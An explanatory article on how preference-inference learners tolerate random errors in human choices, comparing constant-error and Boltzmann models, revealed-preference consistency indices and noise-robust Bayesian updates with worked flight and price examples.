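# How much random error in human choices can preference-inference models tolerate?

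## How can a learner infer what someone wants from what they choose?

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person values from their choices. Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers all study it, and social networks use it to decide which stories and advertisements to show people, based on their past behaviour. A program that infers preferences is called a *learner*. It can observe only a person's choices, which are imperfect evidence of their preferences because people sometimes pick an option that is not the best by their own standards. How well a learner handles these errors depends largely on what it assumes about how people choose.

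### Options, features and reward functions

Booking a flight makes a convenient example, and Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built an experiment on it. A simulated traveller chooses one of three flights, and a learner tries to work out the traveller's tastes. Each flight is an *option*. The facts that describe it are its *features*: departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The traveller's *reward function* is a list of numbers, one per feature, that fix how much the traveller cares about each. On price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, 1 a strong preference for expensive ones, and 0 indifference. An option's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its number:

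$$r(o;\theta)=\sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j(o)$$

where θ is the reward function and φ<sub>j</sub>(o) is the value of feature j for option o. Qiu and colleagues allow five values per feature (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), which makes 625 combinations. They drop the traveller who cares about nothing, and 624 possible reward functions remain.

Suppose travellers consider only two features, price and duration. A thrifty traveller has weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration, and a hurried traveller has −0.5 on price and −1 on duration.

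| Flight | Duration | Price | Reward to the thrifty traveller | Reward to the hurried traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.95 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.85 | −0.80 |

The thrifty traveller's best option is A, which is slow and cheap. The hurried traveller's best option is B.

### Bayes' rule for one choice

Now suppose a learner sees one of the two travellers choose A but does not know which one it is. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes preference inference as inverting a model of decision-making. The researcher first models how a person with given preferences would choose. The learner then uses that model to work backwards from the observed choice to the preferences that would make it probable.

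Bayes' rule does the running backwards. It needs a *prior*, the probability P(θ) that the learner gives each reward function before seeing the choice, and a *likelihood*, the probability P(c | θ, O) of the observed choice c from the option set O if θ were the true reward function. The result is the *posterior*, the learner's probabilities after the choice:

$$P(\theta\mid c,O)=\frac{P(c\mid\theta,O)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(c\mid\theta',O)\,P(\theta')}$$

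The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The posterior from each choice becomes the prior for the next.

The likelihood contains all of the learner's assumptions about human error. If the learner assumes that travellers always pick their best flight, then choice A has likelihood 1 under the thrifty reward function and 0 under the hurried one. The learner then becomes certain that the traveller is thrifty, as long as its prior gave that possibility a nonzero probability.

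That certainty depends on whether the assumption behind it holds. A *mistaken choice* is one that does not maximise the chooser's own reward function, so a traveller who likes long flights makes no mistake by taking the longest one. Picking either of two options that tie for best is not a mistake either. The *error rate*, written ε, is the probability that a choice is mistaken.

### Two ways to model error

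The simpler of the two standard models is the *constant-error model*. Every choice goes wrong with the same probability ε, whatever is at stake, and a choice that goes wrong is equally likely to land on any of the other options. With k options, one of them best:

$$P(c\mid\theta,O)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon & \text{if } c \text{ is the best option under } \theta\\[4pt] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{k-1} & \text{for each other option}\end{cases}$$

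When ε is 20% in the example, the thrifty traveller picks A with probability 0.8 and the hurried traveller picks it by mistake with probability 0.1. If the learner began with even odds, its posterior for "thrifty" is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

The *Boltzmann model* ties mistakes to what they cost. An option's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(c\mid\theta,O)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(c;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{o\in O}\exp\big(\beta\, r(o;\theta)\big)}$$

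The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) explains that someone with β = 0 chooses at random, and that the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1 as β grows without limit. Other names for the formula include "softmax", "noisily rational" and, for two options, the Bradley–Terry model.

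With β = 5, the hurried traveller takes B 65% of the time, C 24% and A 11%. The Boltzmann model makes C more likely than A because C is the smaller mistake, whereas the constant-error model would give the two wrong flights the same probability. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their value, so the model predicts mistakes mainly where the best option and the runner-up are close. After seeing a choice of A, a Boltzmann learner with β = 5 and even prior odds gives "thrifty" a probability of 86%, close to the constant-error figure.

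The error rate at a given β depends on the person's preferences, the options and the units of reward. At β = 5, the thrifty traveller errs 28% of the time on these three flights and the hurried traveller 35%, and both figures would change with a different set of flights. Doubling every reward while halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Two studies that both set β = 1 may therefore be simulating people with very different error rates.

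Which model suits a given person depends on where their mistakes come from. A slip of the finger is about as likely on an easy choice as on a hard one, which favours a constant error rate. Misjudging two similar flights fits the Boltzmann model. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark in which simulated teachers compare pairs of behaviours, combines both kinds of error. It draws the teacher's preference from the Boltzmann formula, then flips the answer with probability ε to imitate an accident. Its tests use one kind at a time, with either β = 1 and no accidental flips, or a perfectly rational teacher whose answers are flipped 10% of the time.

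### Keeping a posterior is not the same as expecting mistakes

A *Bayesian learner* keeps a posterior over reward functions instead of settling on one best guess. A *noise-aware learner* has a likelihood that gives mistaken choices some probability above zero, and a *deterministic learner* has one that gives them none. A Bayesian learner isn't necessarily noise-aware, because its posterior records uncertainty about what the person wants, and its likelihood may still give mistaken choices zero probability, as in the example where the learner went straight to certainty. A noise-aware learner can also report a single answer instead of keeping a posterior.

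All four combinations exist, and most of them appear in the early history of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from behaviour over a sequence of actions. The field began with Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for a reward function that would make it so. A large set of functions qualified, so Ng and Russell used heuristics to pick one that separated the observed behaviour as far as possible from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) instead inferred a posterior distribution over reward functions and allowed the expert to make mistakes. In its likelihood, the probability of an action rises exponentially with the total reward it leads to. The paper also proved that when the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known,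 Ng and Russell's method amounts to returning the single most probable reward function under one particular prior. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, modelled 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers using over 100,000 miles of GPS records, which the researchers knew to be noisy and imperfect. Their model makes higher-reward routes exponentially more likely, and they fitted a single best set of reward weights to it. Ghosal and colleagues describe several groups arriving at the Boltzmann distribution at about the same time and for different reasons. Researchers then extended its use from demonstrations to pairwise comparisons, the data on which developers now train reward models (neural networks that score outputs or behaviour).

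The more recent "Bayesian Assistant" of Qiu and colleagues keeps exact probabilities for all 624 reward functions but does not allow for errors in choices. It gives the observed choice a likelihood of 1 under any reward function that would have produced it and 0 under all others. This does no harm in their main experiments, because the simulated travellers never make errors.

| | Deterministic: assumes perfect choices | Noise-aware: allows for mistakes |
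|---|---|---|
| **One best guess** | Ng and Russell | Ziebart and colleagues |
| **Full posterior (Bayesian)** | Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian Assistant | Ramachandran and Amir |

### Simulated users and how to score a learner

Most of the evidence on random error comes from simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function. With a simulated user, the researcher writes the reward function, generates choices from it, and can then check the learner's answer against it. Lee and colleagues give this and speed as their reasons for simulating teachers. Simulation also lets the researcher set the error rate exactly and change nothing else. But a simulated user errs only in the ways someone programmed. Qiu and colleagues call their simulated travellers highly simplified, and note that real people do not always maximise their utility and may change their preferences over time.

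Researchers score a learner's inferences in several ways. *Held-out accuracy* is how often the learner predicts the best option in choice sets on which it has had no feedback. Qiu and colleagues test this on 100 new sets of three flights after each round. Ramachandran and Amir report the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. *Regret* is how much reward, measured by the true reward function, the person loses when someone acts on the inferred one. Ghosal and colleagues use a normalised version as their main measure.

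A learner can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose a traveller's weights are −1 on all four features and a learner infers −0.5 on all four. Qiu and colleagues use this pair to show that different reward functions can lead to identical choices. Held-out accuracy is perfect and regret is zero, but the distance between the two reward functions is greater than zero (researchers can remove this particular gap by rescaling before they measure). Accuracy and regret can also differ. For the hurried traveller in the table of flights, recommending C and recommending A each count as one miss, but C loses 0.20 in reward and A loses 0.35. A learner that usually finds the second-best option can therefore score poorly on accuracy but well on regret. In practice the scores often move together. Ramachandran and Amir's method beat Ng and Russell's both on distance from the true rewards and on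 the value lost by acting on the inferred ones, and Ghosal and colleagues saw similar trends on the other measures they tried.

### What a published "noise level" measures

Studies also differ in what they mean by a percentage of noise. Some state the error rate. Others state a *replacement rate*, the share of choices that the researcher swaps for a random draw. A random draw from k options hits the best one by luck 1/k of the time, so a replacement rate ρ gives an error rate of

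$$\varepsilon=\rho\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

If random picks replace 30 of 100 choices among three flights, about 10 of the 30 will still be correct by chance, so the error rate is about 20%. The same 30% replacement gives an error rate of 15% with two options and 27% with ten.

Qiu and colleagues define noise as an error rate, the probability that the traveller picks a flight other than the best. To produce their 30% error rate with random picks, 45% of the choices would have to be replaced. Tsvilodub and colleagues borrow the same flight task but define noise by the number of random choices, which is one of the traveller's five in their "low noise" condition and three of the five in "high noise". Those conditions have average error rates of about 13% and 40% if a random pick can land on the best flight, or 20% and 60% if it cannot.

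Each of Tsvilodub and colleagues' low-noise travellers makes exactly one random choice out of five. If each choice instead had an independent 20% chance of error, about a third of travellers would make no mistakes and about a quarter would make two or more.

Lee and colleagues flipped 10% of the answers in their two-option comparisons. Each flip turned a right answer into a wrong one, so 10% of the answers were wrong. If they had replaced 10% of the answers with coin tosses, only 5% would have been wrong.

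## Why can one mistaken choice mislead a learner that assumes perfect choices?

A deterministic learner divides reward functions into those that explain a choice and those that don't. Its likelihood takes only two values:

$$P(c\mid\theta,O)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c \text{ is the best option in } O \text{ under } \theta\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The Bayesian Assistant of Qiu and colleagues uses this likelihood, and the Boltzmann model approaches it as β grows without limit. When Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood, the reward functions that fit the choice keep their relative probabilities and the rest drop to zero. The learner therefore learns only by eliminating reward functions. If it starts with equal probabilities, its posterior is spread equally over the reward functions that fit every choice so far.

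Once the learner has eliminated a reward function, it can't restore it, because the function's probability is zero and zero times any likelihood is zero. Even a hundred later choices in that function's favour make no difference. This is an efficient way to learn from someone who never errs, because the true reward function fits all of that person's choices and is never eliminated. But if the person makes one mistaken choice, the learner permanently eliminates the true reward function.

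### A traveller who makes one mistake

Suppose a traveller will pay up to v dollars to save an hour. The learner considers five values of v ($10, $30, $50, $70 and $90) and gives each a probability of 20%. The true value is $50.

She agrees to pay $20. Someone who values an hour at $10 would have refused, so the learner eliminates $10, and the probability of each of the other four values rises to 25%. When asked to pay $40, she should agree again, but she misreads the offer and refuses. Only someone who values an hour at less than $40 should refuse, and $30 is the only such value left, so its probability rises to 100%. She then correctly refuses to pay $60. Someone who values an hour at $30 would also refuse, so the probabilities do not change.

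The learner is now certain of the wrong value, and the data don't reveal the error because all three answers fit v = 30. The contradiction appears only when someone asks her about $40 again and she says yes. Each row of the table gives the likelihoods of her four answers under one value of v.

| v | Yes to $20 | No to $40 (mistake) | No to $60 | Yes to $40 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
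| $30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row contains a zero, so each row's product is zero and no value remains possible. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the sum of these products, each weighted by its prior, so it is also zero. The rule then divides zero by zero, and the posterior is undefined.

### The chance that the truth survives

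The true reward function survives a choice exactly when the choice is not mistaken, which has probability 1 − ε. If mistakes are independent, its chance of surviving n choices is

$$P(\text{true reward function survives } n \text{ choices})=(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

| Error rate | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 0.08% |
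| 60% | 1% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

At an error rate of 10%, the learner is more likely than not to have ruled out the true reward function after seven choices. Even at 1%, this takes only 69 choices.

More data therefore makes the problem worse. Early choices eliminate many wrong reward functions, but there are only so many to eliminate (Qiu and colleagues' assistant starts with 623), while every choice carries the same risk of eliminating the true one. In the long run, a deterministic learner that watches a fallible person eliminates every reward function.

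The formula does not hold if every traveller makes exactly one mistake in five choices. The average error rate is then 20%, but the learner always rules out the traveller's true preferences.

### Why accuracy falls more gently than survival

A learner that has ruled out the true reward function can still predict most choices correctly. If it is certain that v = 30 when the true value is 50, it mispredicts the traveller only when the price is between $30 and $50. If prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100, it is right 80% of the time.

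Something similar happens with flights. Suppose a traveller makes one mistake in five choices, each among three flights. A wrong reward function agrees with the true one about the best flight in 80% of option sets, and its other predictions are split equally between the remaining two flights. To stay on the list, this function must match all five choices. It has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of matching the four correct ones and a 10% chance of matching the mistaken one, so its chance of staying is 4%. For a function that agrees with the true one in only 40% of option sets, the same calculation gives 0.8%. The functions that stay on the list therefore tend to resemble the true one, because most of the choices they had to match were correct.

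The tendency weakens quickly with more mistakes. With two mistakes in five choices, the closer function survives 0.5% of the time and the more distant one 0.6%, so the closer function is no longer more likely to survive.

Qiu and colleagues' assistant also averages the reward functions on its list and recommends the flight that is best under the average. That average can be close to the true reward function even when the true function is not on the list. Random guessing would still pick the right flight out of three a third of the time, so accuracy has a floor, whereas the chance that the true function stays on the list can fall toward zero.

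### When no reward function is left

A program needs a rule for handling an empty list, but Qiu and colleagues' definition of their assistant's update doesn't include one. The list can become empty when their simulated travellers make mistakes, so the assistant's accuracy with these travellers may depend partly on which rule the program uses.

The simplest rule is to reset to the prior. In the traveller's case, a learner that resets and then applies the last answer (yes to $40) is left with $50, $70 and $90. These include the true value again, but the learner has discarded three answers, two of them correct.

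Ignoring the last choice works out worse here, although it looks more cautious. The learner keeps v = 30 and discards the answer that would have corrected that estimate. It will also discard every later answer that contradicts $30, so its first mistake becomes permanent.

The third remedy is to relax the constraint that every choice must fit. That constraint is common in preference elicitation, the design of questions that reveal what a decision-maker wants. According to *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a major line of that research assumes consistent answers. Each answer rules out some possible utility functions (the economist's counterpart of reward functions), and the next question is chosen to rule out more. Chen and Liu also cite evidence that people's consistency in risky choices averages only about 75–85%.

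A preference for A over B normally requires that r(A; θ) ≥ r(B; θ). *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) loosens each inequality by a small allowance, which keeps the problem solvable when answers are noisy. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) describes an approach that lets a fixed share of the comparisons be wrong by any amount.

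Both approaches keep the traveller's true value on the list. If we count contradictions, $30 and $50 have one each and the other values have two. If we measure their size, $30 and $50 each need an allowance of $10. For example, someone with v = 30 who agrees to pay $40 has overpaid by $10. The values $10 and $70 need $40 each, and $90 needs $80. A tight limit of either kind leaves only $30 and $50, and a third answer about $40 would distinguish between them.

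In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) present a method for choosing questions that restricts the errors themselves rather than the number of inconsistent answers. They illustrate it with a homeless services agency that must allocate scarce housing. They argue that a cap on the number of inconsistent answers allows for very unlikely errors, which makes the recommendations needlessly conservative. Under either approach, someone has to set the limit. A limit of zero gives back the deterministic learner, and a very generous limit rules out no possible preferences.

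A learner can also be designed to avoid the empty list. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, infer from the logs of AI agents which steps of a task must come before which. They mix a small probability of a random step into the likelihood because logging delays can make a step appear out of order. A learner with this likelihood is noise-aware, so one bad log entry can't reduce any hypothesis's probability to zero.

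### The same brittleness in economics

Economists face the same problem in revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson pioneered in 1938. They infer a consumer's preferences from her purchases at different prices. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals a strict preference for the first. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out cycles of these preferences in which at least one is strict. Some continuous and increasing utility function explains all the purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP. This result is Afriat's theorem, which Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) set out in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*.

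Testing GARP therefore checks whether any utility function is left on the list. A single violation shows that the consumer's choices aren't exactly consistent with utility maximisation, however many purchases she made. She can also pass the test despite making mistakes, just as the traveller's first three answers are consistent with a single value of v even though one of them was wrong.

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example of inconsistent choices, adapted here with named goods and quantities ten times larger. In the first week, apples cost $0.50 and loaves $1, and a shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 8 loaves. In the second week, apples cost $1 and loaves $0.50, and she spends $10 on 10 apples. She could have bought the 10 apples for $5 in the first week, so she seems to prefer the mixed basket. But she could have bought the mixed basket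 for $8 in the second week, so she also seems to prefer the apples. These apparent preferences contradict each other, so no increasing utility function fits both purchases.

Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* measures how far the budgets must shrink before such contradictions disappear. A rejected basket now counts as evidence only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the consumer spent:

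$$p^t\cdot x\le e\;p^t\cdot x^t$$

where x<sup>t</sup> is the basket she bought at prices p<sup>t</sup> and x is the one she rejected. The index is the highest e, up to 1, below which no contradiction remains. For the shopper it is 0.8. Below that level the $8 basket no longer counts as an affordable alternative in the second week, and the cycle breaks.

*Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) applied the index to 38 long-term hospital patients who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes and candy. The experimenters halved and doubled prices over seven weeks. The exact test rejected nine patients, nearly a quarter, as utility maximisers, although most of their violations were small. Eight of the nine had an index of 0.91 or more, and the ninth scored 0.81.

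Varian reads an index of 0.8 as allowing the shopper to waste 20% of her income at each purchase. Echenique objects that no utility function fits her choices exactly, so it is unclear what she could have obtained for less. Just to buy the same two baskets, she could have swapped weeks and paid $13 instead of $20, saving 35%. Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret the index more carefully in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. An index of 0.8 means that under some utility function she never overspent by materially more than 20% for the satisfaction she got, and that under every well-behaved utility function she overspent by roughly 20% or more at least once.

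The *Houtman–Maks index* counts choices instead of money, and is the largest share of the choices that a single utility function can explain. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, draw each purchase as a point, with an arrow to every purchase it beats. They then search for the smallest sets of points whose removal leaves no cycles. (They use a slightly stricter axiom than GARP.) Removing either of the shopper's two purchases leaves no cycle, so her index is 0.5.

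The two indices can differ on who errs more. Echenique imagines Alice, who follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten, and Bob, who alternates between two sets. Both have an Afriat index of 0.8, but the Houtman–Maks index is 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, which better reflects how often each departs from a single set of preferences. As Varian points out, though, the Houtman–Maks index discards a whole observation even when the violation is tiny.

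Chen, Lanier and Quah proved that some defect of this kind is unavoidable. For continuous and increasing utility functions, no index can both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score only to data that pass GARP. Suppose the shopper's mixed basket had cost exactly $10 in the second week. Her choices would still violate GARP, but Afriat's index would be a perfect 1, because shrinking the budget by any amount removes the violation. If the basket had cost $10.01, there would be no violation, and the Houtman–Maks index would jump from 0.5 to 1.

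The Houtman–Maks index is easier than Afriat's to apply to a preference-inference model that learns from someone's flight choices. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) points out that Afriat's index needs a budget to shrink, while the Houtman–Maks index needs only a count. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that this count is hard even to approximate for general purchase data. It is easy to compute for a short list of reward functions, because a program can check each function against each choice. The traveller's four answers score 0.75, because $30 and $50 are each consistent with three of them.

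One minus this index is the smallest possible share of mistaken choices, because deleting the real mistakes always leaves a consistent set. The true share can be higher. After the traveller's first three answers, the index was 1 even though one of them was wrong.

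## How does a learner that expects mistakes read a choice?

When a choice disagrees with a reward function, a noise-aware learner lowers that function's probability but never to zero, so later choices can raise it again. The size of the drop depends on the error model. The constant-error model penalizes every disagreement equally, while the Boltzmann model penalizes larger apparent mistakes more.

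### Counting mismatches

Suppose someone makes n choices, each among k options, and a candidate reward function disagrees with m of them about which option was best. Under the constant-error model, each choice that matches has likelihood 1 − ε and each mismatch has likelihood ε/(k − 1). If mistakes are independent, the likelihoods multiply:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid\theta)=(1-\varepsilon)^{n-m}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}\right)^{m}=(1-\varepsilon)^{n}\,\rho^{\,m},\qquad \rho=\frac{\varepsilon}{(k-1)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

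Here ρ is the factor for one mismatch, not the replacement rate. The term (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> is the same for every reward function, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total:

$$P(\theta\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)=\frac{\rho^{\,m(\theta)}\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\rho^{\,m(\theta')}\,P(\theta')}$$

The learner therefore only has to count how often each reward function mismatches the observed choices. Each mismatch multiplies that function's weight by ρ, which is 0.25 for two options and an error rate of 20%. With three options, ρ falls to 0.125 because a mistake picks each of the two wrong options half the time. Setting ε to zero makes ρ zero and brings back the deterministic learner. The choices carry no information if ρ is 1, because mismatches then leave the weights unchanged.

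If all candidates start with equal probabilities, the one with the fewest mismatches always has the highest probability. The share of choices it matches is the Houtman–Maks index for that list of candidates.

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, prove a more general version of this update. In their model, a person's preferences fix a true answer to each question, and a "noise channel" turns it into the answer the learner observes. The channel is a table giving the probability of each observed answer for each true one. In the constant-error model, every true answer has the same chance of being observed correctly, and errors are spread evenly over the other answers. A different table could describe a user who clicks the first option whenever she is distracted. The update is valid only if the probability of each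 observed answer depends only on the true answer. This condition fails if one error makes the next more likely, or if people err more when two options are close.

### The traveller's fourth and fifth answers

The traveller's four answers (yes to $20, a mistaken no to $40, no to $60 and yes to $40) left the deterministic learner with no candidate values. The table shows how the same answers change the probabilities for a learner that assumes a 20% error rate and starts by giving each value a probability of 20%. The last column includes a second yes to $40.

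| v | After three answers | After a fourth (yes to $40) | After a fifth (yes to $40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 mismatch, 15% | 2 mismatches, 9% | 3 mismatches, 3% |
| $30 | 0 mismatches, 62% | 1 mismatch, 36% | 2 mismatches, 14% |
| $50 | 1 mismatch, 15% | 1 mismatch, 36% | 1 mismatch, 55% |
| $70 | 2 mismatches, 4% | 2 mismatches, 9% | 2 mismatches, 14% |
| $90 | 2 mismatches, 4% | 2 mismatches, 9% | 2 mismatches, 14% |

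After three answers, this learner also favours $30, but it still gives the true value of $50 a probability of 15%. After the fourth answer, $30 and $50 are equally likely, and after the fifth, $50 is more likely than $30.

Looking for a threshold by asking whether it lies above or below a given price is a binary search, and the traveller's errors make the search noisy. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) describes this kind of reweighting as a "soft-decision" procedure that weights each hypothesis by how successful its predictions have been. According to the paper, Burnashev and Zigangirov, and later Karp and Kleinberg, showed that a similar procedure is close to optimal for noisy binary search.

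More data now helps. Suppose the learner only has to decide between $30 and $50 and keeps asking about $40, while the traveller errs 20% of the time. The learner will favour the wrong value if more than half of her answers are mistakes. The chance of that is 20% after one answer, 6% after five and 0.4% after fifteen.

### The Boltzmann learner weighs each mistake by its size

Under the Boltzmann model, the reward gap between the options matters. Suppose a person faces two options whose rewards differ by Δ and takes the worse one. Under her true reward function, the log-odds of the right choice against the mistake are

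$$\ln\frac{P(\text{better option})}{P(\text{worse option})}=\beta\Delta$$

This number is the penalty to the true reward function for the mistake. In the constant-error model with two options, the penalty is ln((1 − ε)/ε), whatever the size of the gap. Ghosal and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of options. After a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most e<sup>−βΔ</sup>, so it shrinks exponentially as β rises.

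The table compares the two models, along with a mixture of Boltzmann choices and random ones.

| Reward gap | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Constant error of 10% | Boltzmann with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 30 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Under the Boltzmann model, a mistake between options with nearly equal rewards is only weak evidence against the true reward function. When the rewards differ by 10, a mistake is strong evidence against it, because the learner considers the right choice about 22,000 times as likely as the mistake. With a constant error rate of 10%, the learner considers the right choice only nine times as likely.

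The Boltzmann learner also learns more from correct choices. With β = 0.1 per dollar, someone who values an hour at $50 accepts a $40 offer 73% of the time, and someone who values it at $90 accepts it 99% of the time. If the learner repeats the $40 offer often enough, it can tell these two people apart by how often they refuse. A constant-error learner can't, because both people should accept and it predicts the same error rate for both.

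This extra information is only as reliable as the error model. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call an algorithm's reliance on errors having this specific structure an "undesirable crutch". If a person's mistakes come from inattention, the learner can't use their frequency to infer how strongly she prefers one option to another.

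### How one careless slip misleads it

Suppose the traveller's mistake had come on an easier offer. She still values an hour at $50, but she misreads the $20 offer and refuses it. She then correctly says yes to $40 and no to $60.

A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 per dollar now makes a bad inference. At her true value, refusing $20 cost her $30, which gives that value a penalty of 30. If she valued an hour at $30, she should have accepted $20 and refused $40, so two of her answers would be mistakes. But each would have cost her only $10, for a total penalty of 20. The learner therefore favors $30 over the true value by about 22,000 to 1. A constant-error learner with ε = 10% counts two mismatches for $30 and one for the true value, and gives $30 a probability of just 5%. $10 and $50 are still tied at 43% each.

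The Boltzmann learner moves its estimate towards the slip, which makes the slip less improbable but means treating a correct answer as a mistake. Lowering β shrinks all the penalties in proportion, so the learner becomes less confident in $30, but the slip still distorts its estimate. A lower β also weakens the evidence from her correct answers.

### Adding a small chance of a random choice

The usual repair is to assume that the person mostly follows the Boltzmann model but occasionally picks at random:

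$$P(c\mid\theta,O)=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,r(c;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{o\in O}\exp\big(\beta\,r(o;\theta)\big)}+\frac{\alpha}{k}$$

Here α is a replacement rate. The likelihood of a choice never falls below α/k, however bad the choice looks, which caps the penalty.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this mixture to train reward models for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers set α to 10%, reasoning that raters have some constant chance of error even when one clip is far better. Their model therefore assigns every comparison at least a 5% chance of error, so the penalty for a mistake can't exceed ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

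With the same α, the mixture corrects the error in the traveller's case. After her refusal of $20 and the two correct answers, it assigns a probability of about 46% each to $10 and $50, and 2% to $30. If she then says yes to $40 again, the probability of $50, the true value, rises to 86%. At that point, the plain Boltzmann learner is still split evenly between $30 and $50.

The mixture works because it lets the learner estimate where each mistake came from. If a choice is wrong by 10 units of reward under a candidate reward function, the probability under that candidate that the choice was random is 99.9%, so the choice provides little evidence about the candidate. If the choice is wrong by only 1 unit, that probability is 17%, and the learner treats the choice mainly as a misjudgement.

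Other researchers have arrived at the same formula in different ways. The B-Pref teachers, whose answers flip with probability ε, follow the mixture with α = 2ε. Li and colleagues call their random term a "trembling hand", after the game theorist Selten's idea, and fix its size in advance instead of inferring it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the two-option version to language models' choices, on the grounds that these models choose at random when a choice is difficult. However, the formula gives easy and difficult pairs the same chance of a random choice.

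Knox and colleagues tested whether the random term helps to predict real people's choices, using 1,812 human preferences between short drives in a simulated delivery task. They fitted α to the data, noting that Christiano and colleagues had not explained their choice of 10%. To their surprise, adding the term made no difference to prediction error, to three decimal places, for any of the three preference models they tried. But they had already dropped 58 of 143 subjects for failing a comprehension test, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a drive that hit a sheep. The second filter removes the kind of slip that the random term is meant to absorb, so few careless answers were left in the data. The result suggests that the term is harmless in clean data, but it doesn't show how much the term helps in unfiltered data.

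### Assuming only that people are right more often than not

The mixture still requires someone to specify how choice probabilities depend on reward. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner can work without that specification. Their learner asks an investor to choose between pairs of portfolios and infers which of a finite list of risk attitudes the investor has. They assume that on every question the investor picks the better portfolio with at least some fixed probability above one half. The actual probability may vary between questions, for example because the investor gets tired or two portfolios are close.

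For each candidate attitude, the learner scores the better portfolio 0 and the worse one 1, ignoring how much worse it is. It then applies a Boltzmann formula with coefficient κ to these scores, so each mismatch multiplies the candidate's weight by e<sup>−κ</sup>. This is the ρ<sup>m</sup> rule with ρ = e<sup>−κ</sup>, except that κ is a setting of the algorithm and need not match the investor's real error rate.

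The proof uses the log-odds between the true attitude and a rival, which change only on questions where the two attitudes give different answers. On such a question, a correct answer moves the log-odds by κ towards the truth and a mistake moves them by κ the other way. If the investor is right with probability p, the average movement is (2p − 1)κ towards the truth, which is positive whenever p is above one half. For the traveller, with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.25, each separating question multiplies the odds on the truth by a typical factor of 2.3. The total average movement grows in proportion to the number of these questions, while random setbacks grow only with its square root, so the posterior on the true attitude eventually approaches 1 exponentially fast.

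This guarantee is about the long run, and the bound is very loose. With five candidates, an investor who is right at least 80% of the time, and a learner that uses a tenth of its questions to compare randomly chosen pairs of candidates, the formula guarantees nothing at 95% confidence until about eight million questions. The learner should do far better in practice, because it uses the other nine-tenths to separate its two leading candidates, and the bound doesn't count those questions. The theorem also requires that the true attitude is on the list and that the investor is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, not just on average.

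### Giving each choice its own reliability

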